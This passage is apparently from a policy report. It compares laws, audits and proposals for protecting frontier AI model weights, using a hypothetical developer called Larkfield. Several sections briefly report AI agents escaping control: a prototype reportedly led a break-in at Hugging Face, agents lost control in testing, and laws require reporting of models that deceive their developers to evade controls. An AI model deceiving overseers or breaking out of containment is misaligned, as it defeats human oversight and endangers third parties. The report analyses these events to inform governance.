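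Signatories must also adopt a list of security measures, or alternatives that achieve the same objectives. One measure is to keep a register of every device and location that stores the weights, which would have saved Larkfield's auditor from piecing together an inventory. The code exempts a model from these measures if it is less capable than one anybody can already download. Signatories also send their safety frameworks and reports on their models to the Commission's AI Office. A developer that hasn't signed must comply with the Act in some other way.

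In August 2026, the Commission asked developers about their security. Written answers come from the developer, so they are weaker evidence than an access list that an examiner has checked. But the Act allows fines for incorrect or misleading answers to a formal request, so a company has more reason to be accurate when answering one than when writing a blog post.

### California's duty to publish and comply

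California's SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), its main duties fall on developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous year. These developers must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework describing their approach to ten subjects, including cybersecurity practices "to secure unreleased model weights from unauthorized modification or transfer" by insiders or outsiders.

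This wording covers tampering as well as theft, which the 2023 White House promise did not clearly do. However, the law only requires the developer to describe how it "approaches" the subject. It doesn't set a security level or specify which attackers to defend against. It also doesn't define "unreleased", so a developer might argue that a model has been released once customers can use it through an API, although the more natural reading is that weights are unreleased until outsiders can download them. The clause on weights doesn't cover algorithmic insights.

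The evidence is mostly documents the developer writes about itself. With each new model, the developer must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk and describes how far outside evaluators took part. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, it must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of risks from models used inside the company. Neither document has to include the results of security tests. To protect its cybersecurity, the developer may redact what it publishes, but it must describe the redaction, give a reason where it can, and keep the full text for five years.

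SB 53 requires no outside examiner. A developer's framework must cover the use of third parties to assess risks, but the developer could give them a very small role. Only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is 0.005% of annual revenue for a developer with revenue of $20 billion. The EU's maximum for the same company would be $600 million.

Employees may be a better source of evidence than the published reports. SB 53 protects staff who manage the most serious risks if they tell the Attorney General that their company has broken the law, and large developers must give these staff a way to report concerns anonymously within the company. The night-shift engineer who told Larkfield's auditor about a shared account might not be one of them, but SB 53 leaves an older whistleblower law in force for other staff.

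A developer that materially changes its framework has to publish the new version and a justification within 30 days. Anthropic gave no reason in its public log when it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard in May 2025. The same change would probably require a justification now, but a developer can still weaken its rules before explaining why.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a study of SB 53 from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, defends this design on the grounds that governments don't yet know which rules would work and companies have much of the expertise. Under SB 53, companies design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, and the state checks their claims. One of the study's writers has since joined Anthropic, another the state office that receives incident reports, and an adviser to the study has joined OpenAI.

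Their argument makes sense for risks that nobody yet knows how to measure. It is less convincing for weight security, where an auditor can already count the people who have access or try to copy a dummy file. SB 53 is also weaker on checking compliance than on setting requirements. The Attorney General can subpoena documents once the state suspects a violation, but the law gives no agency the right to test a developer's security routinely. Singer and colleagues accept that the law is only a first step and that California needs to improve its ability to evaluate developers.

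### A theft that nobody has to report

California, New York and Illinois require developers to report a "critical safety incident". The term includes unauthorised access to weights, changes to them and exfiltration, but only if the event "results in death or bodily injury". If a foreign intelligence service copied all of a developer's weights and nobody was hurt, that part of the definition wouldn't require a report. If someone later used the stolen model to help build a weapon, the developer might never learn of the connection.

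The other kinds of incident are also narrow. They include loss of control that kills or injures someone, and harm from a catastrophic risk, which the laws define as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A developer must also report a model that deceives it to get around its controls, but only if the deception occurs outside a test designed to provoke such behaviour and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk. If the July break-in at Hugging Face counts at all, it could only be as deception of this kind.

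| State | Deadline for a report | First public summary from the state |
|---|---|---|
| California | 15 days after discovery | Due from 1 January 2027 |
| New York | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident happened | Due from 1 January 2028 |
| Illinois | 72 hours after the developer has good reason to believe an incident happened | Due by 1 January 2029 |

In all three states, the deadline shortens to 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Each deadline runs from when the developer notices the incident, so a company with poor monitoring has more time to report than one with good monitoring. The reports stay confidential. California's yearly summary will combine incidents and leave out names, so a customer won't be able to tell whether its supplier reported one.

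### New York's version

New York's governor signed the final RAISE Act on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. The clause on weights in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* matches California's word for word and doesn't set a security level either.

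New York's law differs slightly in how much a developer must publish. The developer's framework must describe "in detail" how the company "handles" each subject. This wording may discourage the vaguest policies, since a promise of "appropriate" security would be hard to defend as detailed. The Attorney General can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

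A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will run the scheme and can make rules. It could use them to specify how much detail about weights developers must give. A rule requiring SL3 would go well beyond a disclosure statute, and developers would probably challenge it. Large developers will share the office's costs, so it won't depend on a fee from any one company it supervises. Developers must also register with the office, but registration covers owners, addresses and contacts, not security.

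### Yearly audits in Illinois

Illinois's SB 315 covers the same ten subjects as California's law, including the clause on model weights, and also requires independent audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires them. In Illinois, the duty to publish and follow a framework begins on 1 January 2028. The audit duty begins on that date or 90 days after a company first qualifies as a large developer, whichever is later.

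The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has some useful rules about auditor independence. Neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor must have experience employing or hiring experts in frontier model safety. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can pick another one the following year.

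The auditor may see all materials "reasonably necessary" for the work, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. To protect its secrets, the developer may require the auditor to work on its premises and may restrict copying and note-taking. These limits make the auditor's records a less attractive target for attackers. But banning all notes would also stop the auditor from recording a hash of each file, which would reveal any later changes to it.

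The report must state whether the developer has "substantially complied", and describe any material deviations and the quality of the developer's internal controls. The lead auditor signs the report, which must also explain the methods used, list the people involved and disclose their conflicts of interest. A reader could use these details to spot an audit that relied mostly on interviews with managers.

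The law doesn't specify how thorough the audit must be. It refers to generally accepted auditing standards, but Brundage and colleagues found no accepted, detailed criteria for auditing frontier AI. One firm might therefore read policies for three weeks while another spends months checking logs and buildings. Firms could also disagree about what counts as "material". If Larkfield promised that fewer than 50 people could access its weights and an audit found 59, one firm might call this a serious breach and another a minor counting error.

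State officials will see less than the auditor does. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer publishes a summary and a redacted copy, and sends the redacted copy to the state. If officials ask for the report, the developer may still redact it. The developer could withhold a finding about model weights on cybersecurity grounds, so the Attorney General might need a subpoena to learn why an auditor was dissatisfied.

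According to a summary by Carahsoft, a company that sells technology to governments, the penalties match New York's, and only the state's Attorney General can enforce them.

### California's rules for auditors

Two California bills about auditors became law in September 2026, but neither requires developers to hire them. Under the text in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), a state agency must publish criteria by 1 January 2028 for approving "independent verification organizations" that assess AI risks. The agency must consider these organizations' expertise, conflicts of interest and independence. It must also have a procedure for suspending them that takes account of lapses in their cybersecurity, which is sensible because they will hold developers' secrets.

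The Office of Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks* calls the scheme voluntary, and SB 813 states that no developer has to hire one of these organisations. An early version gave developers a strong reason to hire one, because a certificate would have been a defence against claims that a model had caused injury or damage. Legislators weakened that defence to a presumption that the developer had taken reasonable care, then removed the presumption too. Under the final law, an audit that follows a recognised standard is relevant evidence in such a case but doesn't decide it. Dropping the legal protection weakens the demand for audits, but it also removes a reason to look for a lenient auditor.

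The registry in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026) is stricter. From 1 January 2029, anyone who wants to sell or carry out an audit of AI controls needed to comply with state law must first register. Registered auditors may not review their own work, or assign anyone to an audit who had an important role in its subject at the developer during the previous 12 months. They may not negotiate for a job with the developer during the audit. An earlier version would have also barred them from taking such a job for a year afterwards.

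AB 1405 also requires each audit report to list what the auditor did not assess and any important gaps in evidence or access. Larkfield's old SOC 2 report left out the training cluster without saying so. Under AB 1405, an auditor who agreed to cover all stored weights and then couldn't reach the cluster would have to report the gap. But an auditor hired only to examine the chatbot would not have to, because the cluster is outside the agreed scope.

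An auditor that breaks these rules can lose its registration and be referred to the Attorney General. Licensed accountants can meet many of the requirements by following their own professional standards. The two laws regulate auditors but impose no security duty on developers, and they leave others to decide what criteria an audit uses and whether to have one at all.

### How a published policy becomes binding

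Before these laws, a developer that broke its own safety framework might have faced criticism or a claim that it had misled customers. Under SB 53, a developer has a legal duty to follow the framework it writes and publishes, and breaking it is itself a violation. The state doesn't have to prove that the breach hurt anyone or that a customer relied on the promise.

This gives a developer that makes precise commitments more to lose than one that makes vague ones. Suppose Larkfield has to publish a framework in Illinois, and its auditor finds that 59 people can access the weights.

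| What Larkfield publishes about access | How the auditor can judge the 59 people | Legal risk |
|---|---|---|
| "Fewer than 50 people can access our weights" | Against a number, which Larkfield has missed | A penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation |
| "We limit access to authorised staff" | Against Larkfield's own decisions about whom to authorise | Small, if Larkfield has authorised all 59 |
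| A general description of its approach, with no rule about access | Against nothing | Almost none, unless the state finds the description inadequate |

California's law bans developers from making false or misleading statements about how they follow their frameworks, but it exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Larkfield's security team believed its count, so this exception might have protected the company if it had made the claim in a blog post. The penalty for failing to comply with a framework has no such exception. That gives a cautious lawyer another reason to move precise figures out of the framework and into documents that the law doesn't require.

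OpenAI and Anthropic may already be doing something similar, since both have compliance documents separate from their main safety policies. A company can have innocent reasons for this, because regulators and researchers need different things, but readers should check which document the company has designated as the framework it must obey.

The laws put some limits on vagueness. New York will require detail, and a company that makes its existing framework materially vaguer must publish a reason. Customers may also prefer a developer that commits to numbers. Singer and colleagues count the level of detail in frameworks among the early choices that will shape how California manages risk for years.

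Overall, the laws will probably do more to preserve existing promises than to produce better ones. To get precise commitments, a state would have to set a minimum that every developer must meet, so that developers could not reduce their legal risk by leaving out specific figures. None of the three laws sets such a minimum.

### California's suit against OpenAI

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026 over the break-in at Hugging Face and other incidents. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) describes two claims. One is under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which forbids unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. The other is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, meaning conduct that harms a considerable number of people.

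Both claims rest on general laws rather than SB 53, so they don't depend on what a company has put in its framework. The state may have found this route easier because OpenAI probably didn't break a written rule in July. Bonta instead argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, as the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports.

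In the complaint, Bonta also calls OpenAI's public promises about safety and security deceptive, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major developer has found, and points to the reports it has published and the safeguards it has strengthened since July.

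The state wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged misconduct and pay $2,500 per violation for each defendant. OpenAI told the Attorney General's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. If the court counted 80 violations against each of the two OpenAI companies named in the suit, the penalty would be $400,000. It could be much larger if the court instead counted, for example, each customer who saw a misleading statement as a separate violation.

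An injunction would matter more than the penalties. Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026) says the suit would force OpenAI to introduce monitoring systems and secure testing environments. If the order were specific enough and the court appointed someone to check compliance, OpenAI's obligation would be auditable. It would cover containing models more than preventing theft, and it would bind only OpenAI. As of mid-November, no court had ruled on the allegations.

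The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for consumer protection and competition, has opened a wider inquiry. Reuters' *FTC opens probe into AI giants including Anthropic and OpenAI* reports that an FTC official confirmed the inquiry on 30 September 2026. The FTC can compel companies to hand over documents and act against deceptive claims, which in principle include a false claim about who can access weights. But an inquiry doesn't create a security duty. The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead the government's new Super Intelligence Force, which is to consult AI companies and report on the technology's risks and opportunities, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026).

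### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 has four layers. Each company monitors its models during training and use to keep them from helping with dangerous weapons or breaking into other systems. An internal team checks this monitoring and fixes any faults. An external auditor assesses the same controls, and an independent board committee receives reports from the team and the auditor.

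On 3 December, the signatories met White House officials and agreed on dates, which CNA lists:

- **By 31 December 2026:** form the internal team, hire the external auditor, and announce a process for putting the internal controls in place.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have "minimum internal standards" for those controls, and "aim" to have the board committee meet to review compliance.

The companies have therefore committed to having standards by the end of January, but only to trying to hold a board review. The auditors will start work a month before the standards are due. This could help if the companies ask them what can be tested, but an auditor might also agree to a scope and a fee before anyone knows what it will have to judge.

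The accord leaves out most of the details an assessor would need. It doesn't define who qualifies as an auditor or set a minimum level of security. The published commitments don't specify whether all six companies will have the same standards, how much the auditors may see, whether anyone outside the company will read their reports, or what happens when a company fails an audit. CNA describes the auditor's task as monitoring "model safety", which doesn't necessarily include checking who can copy the weights.

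The signatories have promised to meet regularly to set standards, which could eventually resolve some of these questions. Crowell & Moring warns that such meetings may raise antitrust concerns, and plaintiffs have already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to slow AI development. The companies may therefore be reluctant to agree on expensive requirements without government backing. The accord says only that turning its commitments into law may make sense "over time".

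### Testing a model and inspecting its developer

Governments already test some frontier models before release. The UK's AISI does so, and the US government has had testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI since August 2024. In June 2026, President Trump ordered another voluntary scheme for examining frontier models before public release, according to Crowell & Moring. Such tests rarely concern the security of the weights, although news reports sometimes call them security checks.

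Government testers check what a model can do and whether its safeguards hold, and they need access to the model, often through an API. Security inspectors check who could steal or alter the model, and they need access lists, key records, logs and a visit to the data centre. A developer can do well in either examination and badly in the other. For example, a government might test Larkfield's new model, confirm that it refuses to help with cyberattacks, and approve it for release, while any of the 59 people who can copy the weights could still take them and remove the refusals.

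A test result can help an assessor choose a security level, but it may come too late, because the weights already need protection during training. A government that tests only models intended for release would also miss a research prototype like the one that led the attack on Hugging Face.

### How each instrument measures up

The table tests each instrument against the four conditions, as they apply to protecting weights.

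| Instrument | Criteria | Evidence | Examiner | Consequence | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Weak: "adequate" protection, with no level | Documents and answers the Commission demands | The Commission or its experts, with access to the model | Up to 3% of turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |
| EU code of practice | Partial: the developer names its attackers, including insiders | Frameworks and model reports sent to the AI Office | The Commission, through its powers under the Act | None separate from the Act | Published July 2025 |
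| California SB 53 | Only what the developer publishes | The developer's own reports, with redactions | None required | Up to $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | None for developers | Audit reports, if a developer orders an audit | Approved or registered auditors | Suspension or removal of the auditor | Approval criteria by January 2028; registration from January 2029 |
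| New York RAISE Act | Only what the developer publishes, but "in detail" | The developer's own reports, with redactions | None required | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Only what the developer publishes | Unredacted for the auditor, redacted for the state | An independent auditor every year | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | January 2028 |
| White House accord | None yet; minimum standards due, perhaps without weight security | Unspecified | An external auditor, with no set qualifications | None | December 2026 and January 2027 |
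| California's suit against OpenAI | Whatever a court might order | Documents and testimony in the case | The court | An injunction, loss of profits, and $2,500 per violation | Filed November 2026; no ruling by mid-November |
| Government testing before release | None for weight security | Access to the model | Government testers | None under the voluntary schemes | US agreements since August 2024 |

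## Choosing who sets and enforces a common standard

No American or European law yet sets a specific level of protection for model weights. A government that wanted to set one would have to decide who writes the requirements, who inspects developers and who punishes violations. *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone et al., RAND, 2025) examines how seven American systems of security rules in industries such as electricity, health care and nuclear power handle these choices. It also draws on 17 interviews with people from government, the AI industry and cybersecurity.

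The study found that every system needs four elements: an organisation with enough legal power, staff and expertise to run it; clear security requirements; a way to verify compliance; and enforcement. If one is weak, fewer companies comply. The last three resemble the conditions for an auditable obligation. The study adds the organisation behind them, and several of the systems failed on that element.

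### Lessons from electricity and health care

The clearest improvement came in electricity. In 1965, a power failure in Ontario left more than 30 million people in Canada and the northeastern United States without electricity. The investigation led to an industry body, now called NERC, which wrote voluntary standards for keeping the grid running. Some companies didn't fully follow the standards, and NERC had no legal authority to enforce them. It lobbied for that authority, and Congress granted it in 2005, two years after the grid's largest blackout. Electricity companies must now meet ten standards for critical infrastructure or face penalties.

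The 2005 law gave NERC the authority it lacked, but this took 40 years. There is little public evidence of how much security improved, and Mitch and colleagues found too little data to say which of the systems protects its industry best. In 2019, government auditors found that NERC's standards still left out some recommended cybersecurity practices. Even so, the electricity industry shows that an industry can draft its own rules if a government approves and enforces them.

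HIPAA, the federal law that protects medical records, fell short because the government had too few inspectors. The law covers more than a million organisations, and at one point there were only 60 investigators. If each had checked one organisation a week, they would have needed more than 300 years to check them all once. Investigative staff fell by 30% between 2010 and 2023, while complaints and data breaches rose. In the early years, the government relied mainly on organisations to assess themselves. When it began auditing a sample, it found that many lacked basic safeguards.

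Perhaps a dozen companies develop frontier AI, so a regulator could visit them all, although each visit would be far more demanding than a check on a dental practice. The lesson about self-assessment applies more directly. The US Defense Department also let contractors vouch for their own security, until audits of a sample in 2019 found that some lacked basic protections such as a second login step. Many contractors now need an independent assessment to win contracts.

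Rules can also lapse or become outdated. The government didn't update its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants for more than a decade, and its authority to enforce the rules expired in 2023. A law on weight security should therefore require regular updates to the technical details, but the whole system should not expire if Congress fails to act.

### Four models for AI

Mitch and colleagues outline three ways to enforce a standard for AI developers, and a fourth model that relies on cooperation. They rate each on how much security it would achieve, how likely companies are to comply, and how well it avoids burdening them. The table restates the last rating as the size of the burden.

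| Model | Steps for a developer | Sanction | Security | Compliance | Burden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government-enforced standards | Register the model and assess itself; receive a risk tier; submit a security plan; pass review and inspection; undergo further audits | Correction plan, rising penalties, suspension of operations, public disclosure | High | High | Heavy |
| Authorisation for federal use | Determine the impact level; submit a security plan; pass an outside assessment; obtain authorisation; renew it | Correction plan, suspension or loss of authorisation | Medium | Medium | Medium |
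| Industry certification | Register the model and assess itself; pass an outside audit; satisfy a committee; join a public registry; accept continuous monitoring | Correction plan, suspension or loss of the certificate, public disclosure | Medium-low | Medium-low | Light |
| Self-regulation with government help | None required; the developer may seek intelligence, test attacks and staff vetting | None | Low | Low | Light |

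These ratings are judgements about outlines, since nobody has tried any of the models on frontier developers. The top rating for government enforcement also depends on a capable regulator. The study proposes a new institute in the US Commerce Department. The department's existing AI testing centre has $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent leader, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026). Continuous, in-depth audits might cost $4 million a year per developer, so auditing six developers would cost more than twice the centre's budget.

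Any regulator would also have to decide how precise its rules should be. Detailed rules are easier to enforce, but companies may treat them as a checklist. Rules that specify only a result suit varied sites better, but inspectors then have to judge whether each company's method is good enough. The payment card industry combines the two by setting detailed requirements but letting a company use another method if it can show that the method achieves the same objective. This approach would suit the security of model weights. A rule could require two people to approve every copy of the weights, but still accept a better safeguard if someone invents one.

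### One failed control under each model

Suppose Larkfield, an AI developer, requires two people to approve any copying of its weights, but the rule doesn't cover backups. An administrator could restore a backup and copy a whole model alone. Fixing this would cost $150 million, mostly in delayed research. Larkfield earns $5 billion a year, including $100 million from federal agencies.

Under **government-enforced standards**, a government inspector or test team finds the fault and gives Larkfield a deadline. If Larkfield misses it, the government imposes penalties and eventually a suspension. A suspension that stopped revenue for one month would cost Larkfield about $417 million, so it makes the repair.

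**Authorisation for federal use.** An outside assessor finds the fault if the assessment covers the backups as well as the service that agencies use. Larkfield could then lose its authorisation and the $100 million a year that comes with it. The lost income would exceed the cost of the repair within two years, but Larkfield might decide that government business isn't worth the trouble. Mitch and colleagues warn that strict requirements could drive developers away from a voluntary scheme.

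**Industry certification.** A committee suspends Larkfield's certificate and announces the reason. The repair would pay for itself only if Larkfield would otherwise lose customers worth at least 3% of its revenue for a year. The committee may also hesitate to punish a fault that its other members share. But companies may take a rule more seriously if they helped write it than if a regulator imposed it.

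**Self-regulation with government help.** Larkfield invites government specialists to attack its systems, and they find the fault in its backups. Larkfield can then choose whether to fix it. Developers can likewise ignore the voluntary practices that three US agencies published in October 2026. Those practices identify copying of model weights as a particular concern, according to National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script*.

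If the repair cost only $1 million, Larkfield would probably make it under any of the four models, because losing its weights would cost far more. The choice of model matters most for expensive controls, and stopping a state attacker requires many of them.

### What could start soon

Government enforcement needs an act of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats will have at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate from January 2027. Most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, so four Republicans would have to join every Democrat. Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026) reports that President Trump considers existing powers adequate, which suggests he would veto new rules. Overriding a veto would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans,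 along with every Democrat.

Rules on weight security may have a better chance of passing Congress than most AI rules. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, Wiblin argues that nobody in Congress likes the prospect of China stealing American models, and that a law could require developers to prevent such theft before training more powerful models. He thinks these thefts may already be happening, though no developer has publicly confirmed one.

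Authorisation for federal use needs no new law, because the White House budget office could introduce it through purchasing rules. Trump controls that office too, however. An industry group could start certifying developers immediately, without Congress or the president, but this is one of the weaker options. The highest-rated option therefore faces the most political obstacles.

### Rival proposals

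*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an anonymous proposal from November, would put federal examiners inside the companies. OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026) would rely on federal testing and company frameworks. Anthropic has drafted a federal bill, which Baker Botts summarises in *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* (2026) describes recommendations from a panel advising California's governor. The White House prefers that companies police themselves under the September accord.

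| Proposal | Who sets the security requirements | Who checks | What happens if a developer fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| November framework | Federal agencies | Federal examiners based at the company | Liability for harm after hiding, recklessly ignoring or misrepresenting risks |
| OpenAI's blueprint | Largely the developer, if Congress follows Illinois's law | Federal testers and independent auditors | Unspecified "accountability mechanisms"; testers can't block a release |
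| Anthropic's draft bill | The developer, in a published safety plan | Outside evaluators registered with the government | A judge may halt a model that poses a near-term risk of catastrophe |
| California panel | The state | Licensed auditors, perhaps assigned by the state | Enforceable standards, and emergency shutdown of dangerous models |
| White House | The developers | Auditors the developers hire | Existing law only |

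The emergency powers in Anthropic's bill and the California plan would do little about Larkfield's backups. Anthropic's bill would let a judge act only against the risk that a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control would cause a catastrophe on the scale used in the state laws. An unlocked backup would rarely meet that test before someone had stolen the weights, so a useful standard needs smaller penalties that apply earlier.

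### Federal examiners inside the companies

The November framework is modelled on the oversight of nuclear sites, dangerous pathogens and large banks. Within six months, federal agencies would publish a scale of AI hazards and the safeguards each level requires. Examiners with full access to models and facilities would then check those safeguards, including protection against theft, while the company builds a model. Before Larkfield makes its first backup, an examiner could notice that the company's approval rule doesn't cover backups.

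In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, Gibbons (2026) objects to nuclear analogies in AI policy. Mitch and colleagues point out that AI, unlike nuclear technology, has little history of private security failures causing great harm, so nobody knows how strict the rules should be. A reactor also stays in one place and changes slowly, while a developer may replace its best model within months.

A hazard scale can stay useful as models change if it ranks dangers instead of designs. "Could help a novice make a biological weapon" means the same thing for next year's model, even if the right safeguards have changed. The framework is weaker on enforcement. It presents liability mainly as a rule for military and intelligence AI, and sets no penalty for a company that openly admits a fault and doesn't fix it.

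### Federal testing without a veto

OpenAI's blueprint would require federal testing of the most capable models, but the testers could only recommend changes. thezvi's *OpenAI Offers A New Policy Blueprint* quotes the policy analyst Dean W. Ball, who supports having a civilian agency do this testing mostly in the open. Ball fears that a classified process could lead to companies needing permission to release a model.

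The government can require developers to secure their backups of model weights without deciding whether the public may use the model. A slow or politically motivated agency could hold back a useful product, which is a reasonable concern about releases but a poor reason to make weight security optional. The blueprint calls for a framework similar to Illinois's law, so auditors would probably judge each developer against its own published policy.

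Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, goes further than OpenAI in his legislative outline of 30 November. Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026) reports that he would let the government block models it considers unsafe and place independent evaluators inside companies. Some critics still find this too weak and want a ban on superintelligent AI.

### The case for self-policing

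Trump has questioned why industry leaders would ask for regulation that could bankrupt them, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). A better argument for leaving security to developers is that they already want to protect their expensive models and have the money and expertise to do it. Strict rules could also slow American companies while Chinese competitors continue as before.

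As Nevo argued about SL5, a developer bears only part of the harm from a theft and may fall behind rivals that spend less on security. A common requirement removes this competitive disadvantage among the companies it covers, which is probably the strongest argument for having one.

The White House has intervened to some extent. De Mooy (2026), in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer*, describes a secret framework for reviewing models before release and a 19-day shutdown of Anthropic's frontier models under an export control order. She considers such reviews reasonable but wants published thresholds. American export rules have long stated which strengths of encryption they cover, while officials kept their assessment methods classified. A government could likewise publish the security level it requires for model weights and keep its test attacks secret.

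### Whether large developers would write the rules for themselves

OpenAI and Anthropic are proposing rules that would apply to themselves and their competitors. Critics suspect the two companies want requirements that smaller companies can't afford. Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid* describes a related suspicion, that developers call for a slower pace to cut their own enormous spending.

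Anthropic's proposed thresholds are a good reply to the charge that its rules would shut out rivals. The rules would apply to a developer of very large models only if its annual AI revenue exceeded $500 million or its yearly AI research budget exceeded $1 billion. But a company below both financial thresholds could still build a model that a foreign state wants to steal. It would be safer to base security duties on what a model can do and to help smaller developers with the cost, for instance by giving them access to shared secure data centres.

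Large developers may also benefit from rules that are too weak. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that the strictest state bills on AI made little progress, while modest ones that mirrored industry practice became law. This could be a sign of regulatory capture, or legislators may simply have chosen rules they knew companies could follow. Either way, a standard based on what most developers already do might fall between SL2 and SL3, well below the level needed to stop a capable state attacker.

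The California panel tries to reduce companies' influence by having the state set the baseline. It also wants the state to license auditors and consider assigning them to developers. According to Jefferson Public Radio, Rif Saurous of METR told a state hearing that auditors feel "soft pressure" to stay on good terms with AI companies. The FRONTIER Act, proposed in Congress, would also license assessors and, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, require a yearly federal report on their independence.

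Representative Pramila Jayapal wants to limit the companies' power more directly. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Pramila Jayapal Pitches Bank-Style Federal Charters for AI Companies* (2026) reports that her plan would require AI companies to have a public charter and let them own either AI systems or the infrastructure behind them, but not both. This might help smaller competitors, but a developer that can't own its data centres has to keep its weights on someone else's machines. More outside staff would have physical access to those machines, so the plan would need strict security duties for hosts.

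### One national rule or several state rules

OpenAI and Anthropic both want federal law to override at least some state rules. Londoño (2026) supports this in *The Good, the Bad, and the Uncertain* because he thinks differing state laws would be costly and confusing. He has a point about paperwork, since a developer might need separate audits and reports for each state.

Different security levels across states would cause less trouble. The same servers usually serve customers in every state, so a developer would meet the strictest level once. The bigger risk is that Congress overrides state rules without setting any security level for model weights, which would leave developers with fewer duties than before. Lau and colleagues report that Representative Lori Trahan is revising the FRONTIER Act to override only state laws that are less strict than the Act. That would set a national minimum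 and let California require more.

### Copies and developers outside the country

Even a strong national standard covers only the places its inspectors can enter. Suppose Larkfield gives a partner abroad a copy of its weights to run in a local data centre. American inspectors can't visit without permission from the data centre's owner and perhaps the host government.

The regulator could instead forbid Larkfield from sending weights to any host that hasn't agreed to the same controls and inspections. Larkfield would put these duties in its contracts and be penalized if a partner broke them. The same rule would cover domestic cloud companies and contractors. But a contract can't stop a foreign government from ordering a local host to hand over the weights. If the law there allows such orders, Larkfield may have to keep the weights at home and offer only API access.

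IAPS's *After Mythos* suggests that the NSA offer to help data centres and other hosts of frontier model weights detect and analyse threats. Because accepting the help would be voluntary, this could start without a new law, but the least careful hosts may be the least likely to accept.

Foreign developers are harder to hold to a common standard. IAPS estimates that China's AI industry is seven to eight months behind the American frontier. If a Chinese developer builds a similarly dangerous model and secures it poorly, criminals could steal it however well American companies protect theirs. The United States has some influence through its restrictions on chips. On 16 November 2026, according to Lau and colleagues, the Commerce Department issued a rule to address a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Such rules can limit which models a foreign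 developer trains, but they don't require it to secure those models.

An international agreement could fill part of this gap. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wants countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" on AI safety at the G20 summit on 27 and 28 November 2027, according to IBTimes UK's *Andy Burnham Calls for Global AI Safeguards as Risks Near 'Tipping Point'*. His four proposed safeguards include incident reports and independent assessments of how companies manage risk, but none specifically covers protecting model weights. Unless negotiators add this, a country could sign the compact and still have no rule for protecting the copies it hosts.
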